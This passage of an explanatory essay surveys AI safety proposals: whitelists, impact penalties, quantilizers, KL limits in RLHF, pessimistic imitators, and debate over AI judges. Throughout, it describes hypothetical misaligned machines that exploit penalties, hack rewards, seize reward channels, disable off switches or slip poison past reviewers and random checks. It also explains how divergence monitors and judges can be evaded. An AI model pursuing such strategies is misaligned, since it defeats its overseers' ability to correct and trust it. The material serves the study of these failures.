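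Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where a program earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and lost nothing for breaking things. An ordinary learner broke over 80 vases, while one with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise. Suitable object categories were already defined in these worlds, so the test supports the whitelist penalty but doesn't show that a machine can find the right categories itself.

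The machine can still violate this whitelist, because it maximises its reward minus the penalty. It will break a vase if the reward is large enough. Turner compared this with a method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which the machine may change only listed features unless a person approves an exception. He considered his own version's flexibility an advantage, because he thought the stricter machine would do anything to prevent an unknown effect.

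He also listed many problems with his own proposal. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys its contents but leaves it a hard drive, so the machine incurs no penalty. A machine that begins to represent a floor as many separate tiles may no longer count removing them as a change. If the machine ignores small shifts in probability as sensor noise, it can do damage slowly enough to escape the penalty. The list also has to generalise, because permission to repaint tiles in any of five colours takes 20 separate entries, one for each colour and its replacement. A machine could fill in missing entries by reversing known ones, which would work for tiles but would turn permission to mend vases into permission to break them.

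The most serious problem is what Turner calls clinginess. The machine is penalised for unlisted changes that other people cause, so it has a reason to stop them. It might put every fragile object into some protective stasis before starting its task. One critic thought this the most damning flaw, because a safeguard should not misalign a system that was already aligned. Another suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the machine had done nothing. Turner thought this would help but not solve the problem, because people react to what the machine does, and it would still be penalised for the effects of their reactions.

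The period the penalty covers also matters. If it covers only immediate effects, the machine incurs no penalty if all the vases fall over after it finishes. If it covers long-term effects, a machine asked to cure a fatal disease might cure the patient and then kill him, because a living patient would keep causing changes that aren't on the whitelist.

### Penalties on total impact

An impact penalty needs no list, because it discourages every kind of change. The designer chooses a null policy, under which the machine does nothing, and compares each plan π with it:

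score(π) = reward(π) − λ × distance(world under π, world under the null policy)

λ is the weight of the penalty. Yudkowsky hoped that "big impact" would be easier to define than "bad impact", so that a machine could avoid large harms by avoiding all large effects.

The smallest total impact can itself be extreme. Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine that builds a house for its operator. Suppose the building work adds 10 to the distance and the operator's new life in the house adds 30. If locking him out adds only 1, the machine can reduce the total from 40 to 11 by building the house and locking him out. Arbital's *Low impact* says that a machine told to cure cancer with minimum impact might find other ways to keep the number of deaths constant. The machine might also alter its programmers so that they behaved as if it had done nothing. Yudkowsky adds that a machine might freeze everything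 within reach, or change people's brains so that nobody notices their cars are pink.

In all these cases the penalty has become a selection criterion, and the machine pushes it to an extreme as it would any other. Chaotic systems cause the opposite problem, because any action will eventually rearrange the atoms in the atmosphere. A penalty that counted every atom would therefore do little to discourage the machine from choosing where they go.

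Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that are caused by achieving the goal, such as the operator moving into the house. But this would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, and it would not exempt spending money on materials, which most people would accept. Taylor and colleagues therefore also suggest asking the operator about possible effects.

Conservative planning would help against some of these extremes, since freezing the surroundings and editing brains are very unusual steps. It would help less with the house, because locking a door is ordinary.

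### When no ordinary method exists

Yudkowsky's task of copying a strawberry cell by cell is hard to do under any of these restrictions. Shopping, gardening and plant breeding can provide two strawberries, but not two with matching cells. If every successful plan needs new biotechnology, a planner that allows only ordinary steps has no plan that would work. It must refuse the task, loosen its limits or ask somebody.

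Refusing is safe, but it gives up the tasks for which people would most want a very capable machine.

A planner can loosen its limits by raising the amount of unusualness it allows until some plan passes. The first plan to pass has the lowest measured unusualness of all the successful plans, so it tends to be one whose unusualness the measure underestimates. This is another case of the optimizer's curse. A fixed limit also has errors, but it can reject every plan, which a limit that keeps rising never does.

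Asking works in the KWIK framework because the learner gets the correct label whenever it abstains. Li and colleagues show that the learner can cope with random noise by asking repeatedly. It needs at most 185 answers to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with a 95% chance of success. Repeated asking helps if people make independent mistakes, but not if the same hidden flaw fools everyone.

It may not even be clear what to ask. *Conservatism in neocortex like AGIs* considers a machine with a circuit that detects when the machine is confused, but its author is unsure what should happen once the circuit activates. The confusion might mean that the machine's basic concepts are breaking down, or only that it has misunderstood some detail of protein dynamics. A machine inventing its own biology could easily have both problems.

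Taylor and colleagues warn that even a person smarter than the machine may fail to judge its work, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A program can copy a novel and disguise it with simple rewording, or hide a message in the least significant bits of a picture. One proposed remedy is for the machine to submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books its story borrows from. But nobody knew what a report should contain to reveal an offence that people hadn't thought of. If a strawberry plan had ten dangerous steps, a reviewer who caught each one 90% of the time would catch all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming independent errors.

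People can judge a step more easily when the task doesn't require it. A biologist might not know whether a newly designed enzyme is safe, but anyone can see that copying a strawberry doesn't require a fortress, a second AI or a disabled off switch. Flagging should therefore work better against unnecessary steps than against the new biotechnology, unless the machine hides them inside the biotechnology.

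People could also demand that the machine be able to stop. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if the machine can, at any point, turn it fairly quickly into one with low impact. If the machine had built nanomachines, they would have to switch off too. A person could then let an unfamiliar step begin without fully understanding it, as long as any harm became visible while there was still time to stop. But this requires a safe measure of impact, which nobody had.

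## Choosing ordinary behaviour instead of the best

A machine with restrictions on its steps still chooses the highest-scoring plan that remains, which may be a harmful one that the restrictions failed to rule out. Another group of proposals changes how the machine chooses. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with a machine that is asked to paint a car pink. It paints one car and stops, because nothing drives it to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

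Mildness would also reduce the demands on the other safeguards. The machine that locked its operator out of his new house did so because it was minimizing a measure of impact. A milder machine would stop once the measure was fairly low, so a subtle flaw in the measure would matter less.

But mildness is hard to maintain, since even a satisficer may build a maximiser. Arbital points out that a very clever human who wanted to avoid unreasonable effort might eventually build an AI to do the work, because that would be easier.

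### Drawing from the top of ordinary behaviour

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called the quantilizer. It starts from a base policy, a reference pattern of behaviour that gives each action a probability. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the suggested example is the probability that a person would take the action. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected score.
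2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

If q is 1, the machine imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the base policy might do. If q is 1/10, it behaves like a person on the best tenth of their days, as judged by the score.

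The random draw protects against errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a picker who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits the harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Outside the top fraction, Q(a) is zero. Inside it, the quantilizer divides each probability by q so that they add up to 1. For every action, then,

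Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. If ordinary behaviour causes some disaster once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 causes it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top hundredth, because it takes those actions a hundred times as often as the base policy does. A maximiser has no such limit and takes a disastrous action every time if that action ranks first.

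In the earlier illustration, one accepted option in 1,000 was bad, and a machine that took the best of a million options chose a bad one more than 99.9% of the time. If the base policy draws from the same options, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 chooses a bad one about 2% of the time, and the bound limits that chance to 10%. More computing power doesn't raise these figures, because it only helps the machine locate the start of the top hundredth more exactly. But the good options the quantilizer picks have an average score of about 2.7, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million.

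Arbital gives another reason for drawing at random, based on an imagined adversary who can make any outcome as bad as he likes, provided that ordinary behaviour still turns out tolerably on average. He can make a plan that is very unlikely under ordinary behaviour catastrophic with little effect on that average, so a machine facing him should choose at random from many good plans instead of settling on one.

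The bound also applies to building maximisers. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 will build one at most a hundred times as often as its base policy would, and a base policy that imitates people making burritos would almost never build one.

### What the bound takes for granted

Carey divides what people really want into two parts, the score they wrote down and everything they left out. The bound holds only if the base policy does tolerably well on the second part. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. For example, cooks hardly ever put botulinum in burritos, even though nobody tells them not to.

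The bound also needs the omitted part to consist of harms and not benefits. Suppose ordinary behaviour brings an unmentioned benefit worth 1 in 99% of cases, and a loss of 99 in the 1% of cases that score highest. On average the two cancel, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer with q at 1/100 draws only from the cases that lose 99. If the unmentioned benefits have an upper limit c, and the omitted part costs ordinary behaviour no more than k on average, Carey's guarantee is that the omitted part costs the quantilizer at most

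k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With no limit on the benefits, the quantilizer has no guarantee. When the omitted part can only be harmful, c is zero and the formula reduces to k/q. In that case, no other strategy has a better guarantee, and any strategy that might take an action the base policy never takes could do unlimited damage.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real aim. A car in a valley scored points for being far to the right, and a maximising program stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, so it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring runs from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations.

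The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only in pinball. The results support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but they give little evidence that it improves on imitating people.

In these tasks, people supplied the base policy by playing. For a general-purpose machine, it is harder to say where a trusted base policy would come from, a question *Embedded Agency* also raises. Somebody would also need to know how likely rare disasters are under that policy, which is as hard to check as the error rate of a boundary. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

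### Tasks that people almost never manage

The bound is most useful when ordinary behaviour often succeeds. If the base policy completes a task with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds every time only if q is no larger than p, because otherwise its top fraction includes failures. This table shows the bound for a disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million tries.

| How often ordinary behaviour succeeds | Largest q that always succeeds | Limit on the chance of disaster |
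|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 1/2 | 2 in a million |
| 1 time in 100 | 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 time in a billion | 1 in a billion | None (the formula gives 1,000) |

A burrito belongs in the first row, and copying a strawberry cell by cell belongs in the last row or perhaps far below it. Accepting failure half the time would let the designer double q, but this would only halve a figure that is a thousand times too large to be informative.

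The actual risk could be lower than the bound. When q equals p, the machine draws at random from the successful attempts, so its risk is the fraction of those that are harmful. If everyone who managed to copy a strawberry did so carefully, the machine would too. But if one attempt in a billion succeeds and one in a million is a disaster, the bound can't rule out that every success is a disaster. A designer who chose a larger q for safety would get a machine that mostly fails. According to Arbital, quantilizers can be expected to fall short in this way whenever good results are very unlikely by default.

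One critic described the same limit in terms of information, noting that choosing from the top 1/2ⁿ of all strategies is roughly equivalent to having a perfect optimizer that can send out only n bits. With q at 1/100 that is about 7 bits, and with q at one in a billion it is about 30. How much harm a few bits can do depends on the base policy. If it imitates people, two bits only choose among four human attempts. If it generates random computer programs, 30 bits might be enough to specify something dangerous. The critic's conclusion that quantilizers were a failure, because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and weren't satisfied with it, is therefore too strong.

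Designers could instead make the task easier. In one proposal, a machine has to make a single paperclip and gets no credit for a second. People put steel, melting equipment and manipulator arms within its reach. Many safe plans then succeed, so q can stay high. This works if people already know roughly how to do the job, as they do for paperclips but not for strawberry cells.

They could also divide the job into steps that each succeed fairly often. Suppose the job has ten steps, the machine uses q = 1/10 for each, and ordinary behaviour causes disaster at most once in a million tries at any step. The machine's risk of disaster is then at most 1 in 100,000 per step, and these limits add up to 1 in 10,000 for the whole job.

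This does not prevent harms that come from several steps combined. A person might buy an unusually large batch of tomatoes one time in ten, but would do so ten times in a row only once in ten billion. If large batches score well, a machine that draws from the top tenth each time could buy one on every job and end up with all the city's tomatoes. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in a system with finitely many states, but it assumes that the costs are independent, which is doubtful in the tomato case. It also shows that a computer can find the resulting policy about as easily as it can solve an ordinary optimization problem of this kind.

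### How conservative to be

Even for an ordinary task, somebody has to choose q, and Armstrong (2020) argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to do so. Partial maximisers, such as quantilizers, push a score only part of the way to its maximum. Their behaviour is clear at the extremes, where they act like either the base policy or a maximiser. In between, the result depends on how the score relates to what people really want, and nobody can plot that relationship without fully defining what people want.

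He imagines two possible worlds. In one, lowering q improves matters until q reaches a critical level, below which real value collapses. In the other, lowering q makes almost no difference until it is well below that level. Any q low enough to help in the second world would be disastrous in the first, so if both worlds are possible, no single q suits both.

Making the machine pessimistic about uncertain outcomes doesn't avoid the difficulty. Armstrong asks what a conservative AI should do when it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

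In an earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, he considered telling the machine that fully maximising its score would be worse for people than some default behaviour. The machine could then rule out many accounts of what people value, and would no longer maximise the score blindly. One commenter objected that it would probably find a different policy with a similarly high score that this fact didn't rule out.

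Another source gave an example in which knowing that the score goes wrong doesn't reveal when to stop. People value x + 2y but measure only x. At first x is 2 and y is 10, for a total of 22. The two quantities draw on a shared pool of 20, so x can rise to 10 without affecting y, which brings the total to 30. If x rises to 20, y falls to zero and the total drops to 20, below where it started. Every increase in x would have done harm if the pool had been fully used from the start, and none would have if the pool were unlimited. Nobody could tell these cases apart by looking at x.

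Armstrong later questioned whether designers should use conservatism as a separate rule. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he argues that if designers have a reason to think caution will work, they can build that reason into the machine's probabilities, and the machine can then weigh caution against other possible gains.

A sceptic of most alignment proposals objected more generally that mildness weakens the bias behind Goodhart's Curse without removing it. This is correct. In the earlier example, where every option is worth zero, a quantilizer with q at 1/10 would still overestimate its choice by about 1.75 on average, compared with nearly 5 for a machine that takes the best of a million. The sceptic wanted a method that kept the deviation finite however strong the optimizer became, and doubted that anything so mild would do better than choosing at random. A quantilizer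 sets a finite limit, but only relative to its base policy. Someone also pointed out in reply that mild effort is not the same as random effort, since a friend who helps with an essay without going all out is still helping.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization, expecting it to reduce performance significantly because it limits all of a system's planning and not just the harmful part. The paper doubts that the added safety is worth this loss. The table above supports the expectation of a significant loss for difficult tasks, but a quantilizer would lose very little on burritos, where people succeed half the time or more.

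### Limits on KL divergence

Developers of language models already use a relative of the quantilizer. They train a model to imitate text that people have written, and then train it further to earn a high score from a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual form of the reward in this second stage:

r = r_θ − λ × KL(π ‖ β)

Here r_θ is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, β is the base policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. According to the textbook, most implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another:

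KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/β(a)]

The divergence measures how much evidence, on average, an observer watching the actions would gain that they came from π rather than β. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If π always takes an action that β takes one time in 100, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If π might take an action that β never takes, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit forbids that action.

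A quantilizer with q = 1/100 stays within a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base policy, but a machine restricted only by that KL limit is not necessarily as safe. Suppose the machine can gain by causing a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy. The quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000 tries, while the KL limit allows it about 38% of the time. This is because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and behaving normally in the other 62% of cases adds almost nothing to it.

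Chi-squared divergence instead averages the ratio itself. A chi-squared limit loose enough to permit the same quantilizer would hold the chance of the disaster to about 1%. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that chi-squared limits give guarantees that KL limits cannot. The paper studies robots that plan by sampling many possible actions and comparing them on a reward learned from human preferences. The sampling method keeps the planner close to a base policy in KL divergence by construction, yet the paper reports that these planners still exploit the learned rewards.

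Some other measures would be much worse. One is total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others. A machine allowed to move 1% of its probability could put that whole 1% on a plan that no person would ever carry out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the machine's score. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of somebody trustworthy.

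### Copying a trusted person imperfectly

In practice, a learner builds a base policy β by imitating a trusted policy τ, such as the behaviour of careful people, and the copy is imperfect. Training keeps KL(τ ‖ β) small, and the limit keeps KL(π ‖ β) small. Designers hope that π will then be close to τ as well.

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that this doesn't follow. In their coin example, the trusted policy τ never produces heads, but the imitation β produces heads 0.5% of the time because the many tails it has seen don't rule out heads. KL(τ ‖ β) is then about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. If the machine copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from β is zero, but its divergence from τ is infinite because it sometimes does something the trusted policy never does. If heads stands for disabling the off switch, a limit of zero nats on divergence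 from β doesn't prevent it.

In the example the machine only inherits the imitation's mistake. Theorem 1 concerns a machine that looks for such mistakes and makes use of them. It assumes an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of how people behave. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and the imitator adjusts the weights as it sees more data. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of preferring simple explanations. The proof then goes as follows:

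1. Take any program that predicts what people do, and any event E that has never happened.
2. Add an instruction to the program that once E happens, it should stop acting like a person and follow a policy whose expected score is close to the maximum. Suppose this adds Δ bits.
3. The longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio.
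4. Every program in the imitator's mixture has a longer version of this kind. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability therefore belongs to the high-scoring policy.
5. The machine can switch to that policy at a total cost of at most about Δ bits, however long it goes on following it.

If Δ were 20, the imitator would assign the high-scoring policy a probability of at least one in a million. Switching to that policy would add up to about 14 nats of divergence. Over the next 10,000 actions, that averages 0.0014 nats per action, so a designer who monitored the divergence per action would see almost nothing wrong.

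The size of Δ depends mostly on how long it takes to describe the event and the machine's utility function. A utility function such as "add up the rewards" has a very short description. Δ also includes a term that depends on the target score and on the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to interpret. The rest of Δ is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

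The bound contains no term for people's behaviour. The humans in the training data might never take control of their reward signal, but the imitator has no data on what they do after E, so it must assign non-negligible probability to a simple departure from their habits. E can be any simple event that hasn't happened before, so the machine only has to wait for one.

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy fits within a modest limit, but not that such a policy is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on a separate argument that a machine could secure near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of the reward away from people. The harm also depends on the machine being clever enough to find such a strategy. A tight enough limit on the total divergence would still prevent the takeover, but would leave the machine little room to improve on the people it imitates.

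### Why more data helps so slowly

An imitator that has seen more data encounters fewer new events, and simple ones become rarer, so Δ grows. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event in their life last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. A designer might hope to loosen the limit as the data grow.

Proposition 2 limits how fast this can happen. The complexity of an event is the length of the shortest program that recognises it. As t increases, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur for the first time after time t eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of t, which in base 2 rises from about 4.3 when t is a million to only about 5.3 when t is a trillion. In the long run, the safe limit rises even more slowly.

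Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The parallel is loose, since car companies don't use Solomonoff induction and no real learner can. Cohen and colleagues present the idealised imitator as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if it fails, people should be wary of systems that come closer to it. A cruder imitator might be safe only by luck, because it never considers the strange possibilities.

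### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To test whether part of the argument applied to real systems, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained only to predict text. The same model wrote the student's replies. A second, smaller model rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

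The usual penalty was hard to tune. When it was low, it stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher had found a strategy with a high reward. When it was high enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation into the model. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

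With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply was scored as neutral and earned 0.5. Because the rewards were summed, the teacher was again selecting for the number of replies, and it even switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. It used most of its nats in the first few replies, after which silence was likely under the base policy anyway. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence every time, but it used nearly its whole budget trying.

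A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base policy would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who kept responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They concluded that the simulated teacher had probably strayed further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it, as in the coin example.

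Cohen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of conversations. It chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%, and it chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82.3%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat teacher gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat teacher gave them more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

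The experiment used few training runs and models that are now old, and the worst behaviour it produced was a teacher being rude. It also did not test the theorem's claim that the policy is simple because it maximises the score, since silence would have been simple under any score. But the machine did find a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, incurred a one-time penalty for entering it, and kept to it while staying within a fairly tight limit.

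*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, because that model overrated unfamiliar answers. With a reward model designed to give pessimistic scores, training did better without any penalty. A limit on divergence may therefore be unnecessary if the scores are pessimistic enough, but they must then be pessimistic about every kind of answer the search can reach.

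### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues put the pessimism in the imitator. Instead of averaging over all the programs that might explain people's behaviour, it keeps a set of the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two explanations of a cook remain:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
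|---|---|---|---|
| Cook on the stove | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Use the microwave | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Threaten a neighbour | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 90%, and in the remaining 10% of cases it asks a person what to do. An ordinary imitator would average the two columns and leave a small chance of threatening the neighbour, which an optimizer could exploit.

If the true explanation μ is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action can never exceed its true probability. A policy's divergence from the imitator ν is then at least as large as its divergence from the real person:

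KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any policy that stays within the limit for the imitator therefore also stays within it for the person. Proposition 1 showed that an ordinary imitator couldn't ensure this. If the person would never do something, the machine will never do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee has three main conditions. The people must never do the thing the designer wants to prevent. The true explanation must be among those the imitator can consider, as in the KWIK framework. And the imitator must keep enough explanations in its set. A parameter α sets how implausible an explanation can become before the imitator drops it. For the true explanation to stay in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be below δ times that explanation's starting weight. If that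 weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. The designer doesn't know the weight, and a very small α keeps many strange explanations in the set, so the explanations disagree more and the imitator asks more questions.

The machine asks less often over time. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in earlier work that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds the results over all steps, the total is finite. This still allows many questions. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the total would be finite, but the machine would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps and never stop asking altogether.

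Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to consider far too many programs. Replacing the full set with a handful of separately trained models may be a step in the right direction, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same explanation. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what the machine can achieve, and expect it to be decently superhuman at best. If the task is to copy a strawberry cell by cell, the machine may have nobody to imitate. If no person would ever take the necessary steps, the pessimistic imitator assigns them a probability of zero, and the machine has to ask people who don't know how to do the task either.

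## Whether a judge could replace the narrow boundary

People can sometimes tell whether a machine has done a task well even if they can't do it themselves. Someone who has never cooked can send back a stale burrito, and a food laboratory can reject a poisoned one. Paul Christiano thought such a judge might make special work on narrow concepts unnecessary. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Arbital in March 2016, using the burrito problem as their example.

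### The most probable burrito

Christiano (2016) began by proposing that the machine make the object most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky doubted that this would have the same effect as a conservative boundary, because a machine that had seen fresh burritos approved and stale ones rejected might make one that was unnaturally fresh.

Suppose the fresh burritos are 55% to 60% water and the stale ones 36% to 41%. The machine learns a rule that puts the odds of a burrito being good at even at 48% water and doubles them with each further percentage point. At 60% water the odds are 4,096 to 1. At 90%, which most people would call soup, they are over four trillion to 1. The machine therefore gives the soup higher odds of being a good burrito than it gives any burrito people showed it.

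The machine could avoid this if it also considered a second explanation of the examples, that good burritos contain between 55% and 60% water. Going from 60% to 90% water raises the probability of success by less than 1 in 4,000 if the first explanation is true, but reduces it to zero if the second is. The machine will therefore choose a real burrito with 60% water, the most the approved range allows, as long as it gives the second explanation a probability above about 1 in 4,000.

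Christiano's method can produce a conservative result without anyone asking for one, if the machine generates the narrow explanation. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility, but thought building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the machine might learn how people classify burritos and then present a weird object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain it is one. If the machine takes "burrito" to mean whatever people call a burrito, this object scores higher than a real one. More hypotheses about water wouldn't solve this problem. He offered the example only as a rough indication of where the two approaches might differ.

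### A judge that people can run

Three days later, Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope the machine will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever a certain judge would accept as one, given enough time. The judge is a procedure people can run, so the machine only has to avoid mistakes about its verdict.

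He argued that nobody needs to work on narrow concepts in the second situation. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a machine that learns it can get a high reward by making only such burritos. For example, if the judge would accept a new recipe with 95% probability and a familiar one with 99.9% probability, the machine does better with the familiar one. Training on this reward therefore already makes the machine cautious.

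This deals with the machine's mistakes about what the judge will accept, but the judge can also be wrong about burritos. If the judge accepts a poisoned burrito as readily as a safe one, both earn the same reward. If some trick wins acceptance 99.99% of the time, it earns more reward than the familiar recipe. So even if a safe burrito would earn a high reward, the machine may not choose it. Christiano's argument assumed a good enough judge, and he said that building one would require solving several big research problems.

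Yudkowsky found both halves of the argument puzzling. He thought that generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal test for them. The test would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power, which might require a theory of what idealised humans would conclude. He also asked whether Christiano was imagining an inviolable machine that rated burritos. Otherwise, the machine making the burritos could include a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about, or seize the channel that delivered its reward.

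These two failures need different remedies. A better judge might detect the poison, but better food testing won't help if the machine takes over the reward channel, because it can then get reward without making a burrito. The judge would have to notice the takeover while the machine was still planning it.

### How strong the judge has to be

Christiano replied that the key question was whether the judge must be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the producer. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain. He believed Yudkowsky expected the opposite.

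Giving the judge a modest advantage is practical because it doesn't have to examine everything. If it checks a random 1% of cases, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each as the producer did, and the total computing power used rises by only half. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* makes a similar case for human overseers. If each decision has only a small chance of involving a person, one person can oversee many machines and take minutes or hours over a choice that a machine made in seconds.

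Random checks can be enough for training, as long as the producer can't tell which cases the judge will examine. They are much less useful for stopping a particular bad burrito. If a machine makes a million burritos and poisons one in 10,000, it makes about 100 poisoned ones, and a judge that checks 1% of the burritos will see about one of them. By then people may have eaten the other 99. A designer who wants the judge to block every dangerous action has to have it check every action that might be dangerous, which eliminates most of the work saved by random checks.

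In the comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano proposed two further ways to help the judge. The first is to have the judge evaluate the steps of a plan before the producer takes them. This resembles flagging unusual steps for a user, except that the judge decides whether a step is acceptable. The judge could then reject a plan to seize the reward channel before the producer carried it out.

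The second is to let the judge look at the producer's computation and at the training that produced it. The judge could also change the training so that the computation becomes easier to understand. Christiano's reason involves a condition called epistemic efficiency. A judge is epistemically efficient relative to the producer if the producer can't predict which way the judge's estimates are wrong. Let J(x) be the quality that the judge expects of burrito x, and P(x) the quality that the producer expects once it knows the judge's estimate. Under this condition,

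P(x) = J(x) for every x

and the burrito that looks best to the judge is also the one the producer honestly expects to be best. Both could be wrong about it, but the producer couldn't knowingly deceive the judge.

The condition fails as soon as the producer knows one relevant thing the judge doesn't. If the producer knows about a poison that has never occurred to the judge, J(x) could be 0.99 while P(x) is 0.01. This can happen even if the judge is smarter overall, because the producer may still think of something the judge doesn't. Christiano compared the problem to offence against defence, and wanted the judge to inspect the computation to find such thoughts.

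Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an example where the action alone doesn't give a judge enough information. A producer outputs a string of symbols, and the judge can't tell whether the producer chose the string at random or computed it from a hidden input beginning with 111. A judge that could see the producer's thinking could use everything the producer knew, but it would have to understand something about how the producer thinks. *Informed oversight* says a solution that assumed less about this would be better.

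Christiano conceded that people can't simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito. He expected that some strategy would let the judge win, but called this the biggest open problem for his approach. The two men therefore disagreed less than the argument suggests. Both thought an unaided judge would fail, but they disagreed about whether its other advantages would make up for that.

### Whether to leave caution to the learner

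They also disagreed about which problems deserved work in advance. Christiano thought a human judge would consider most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list, including side effects, when deciding whether to approve a step. The judge would reject plans with huge side effects, and the machine would learn to avoid such plans. He argued that this approach turns vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones, and that researchers have generally done better by letting systems learn than by writing rules for them. Researchers could then work on any part that proved hard to learn.

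Christiano called it an empirical question which parts would be hard. Yudkowsky worried that no experiment would settle it before it mattered. If simple systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them, while Yudkowsky could discount good behavior because the tests resembled the training too closely to provide evidence about a much more capable system. Yudkowsky was not against trying both approaches in parallel.

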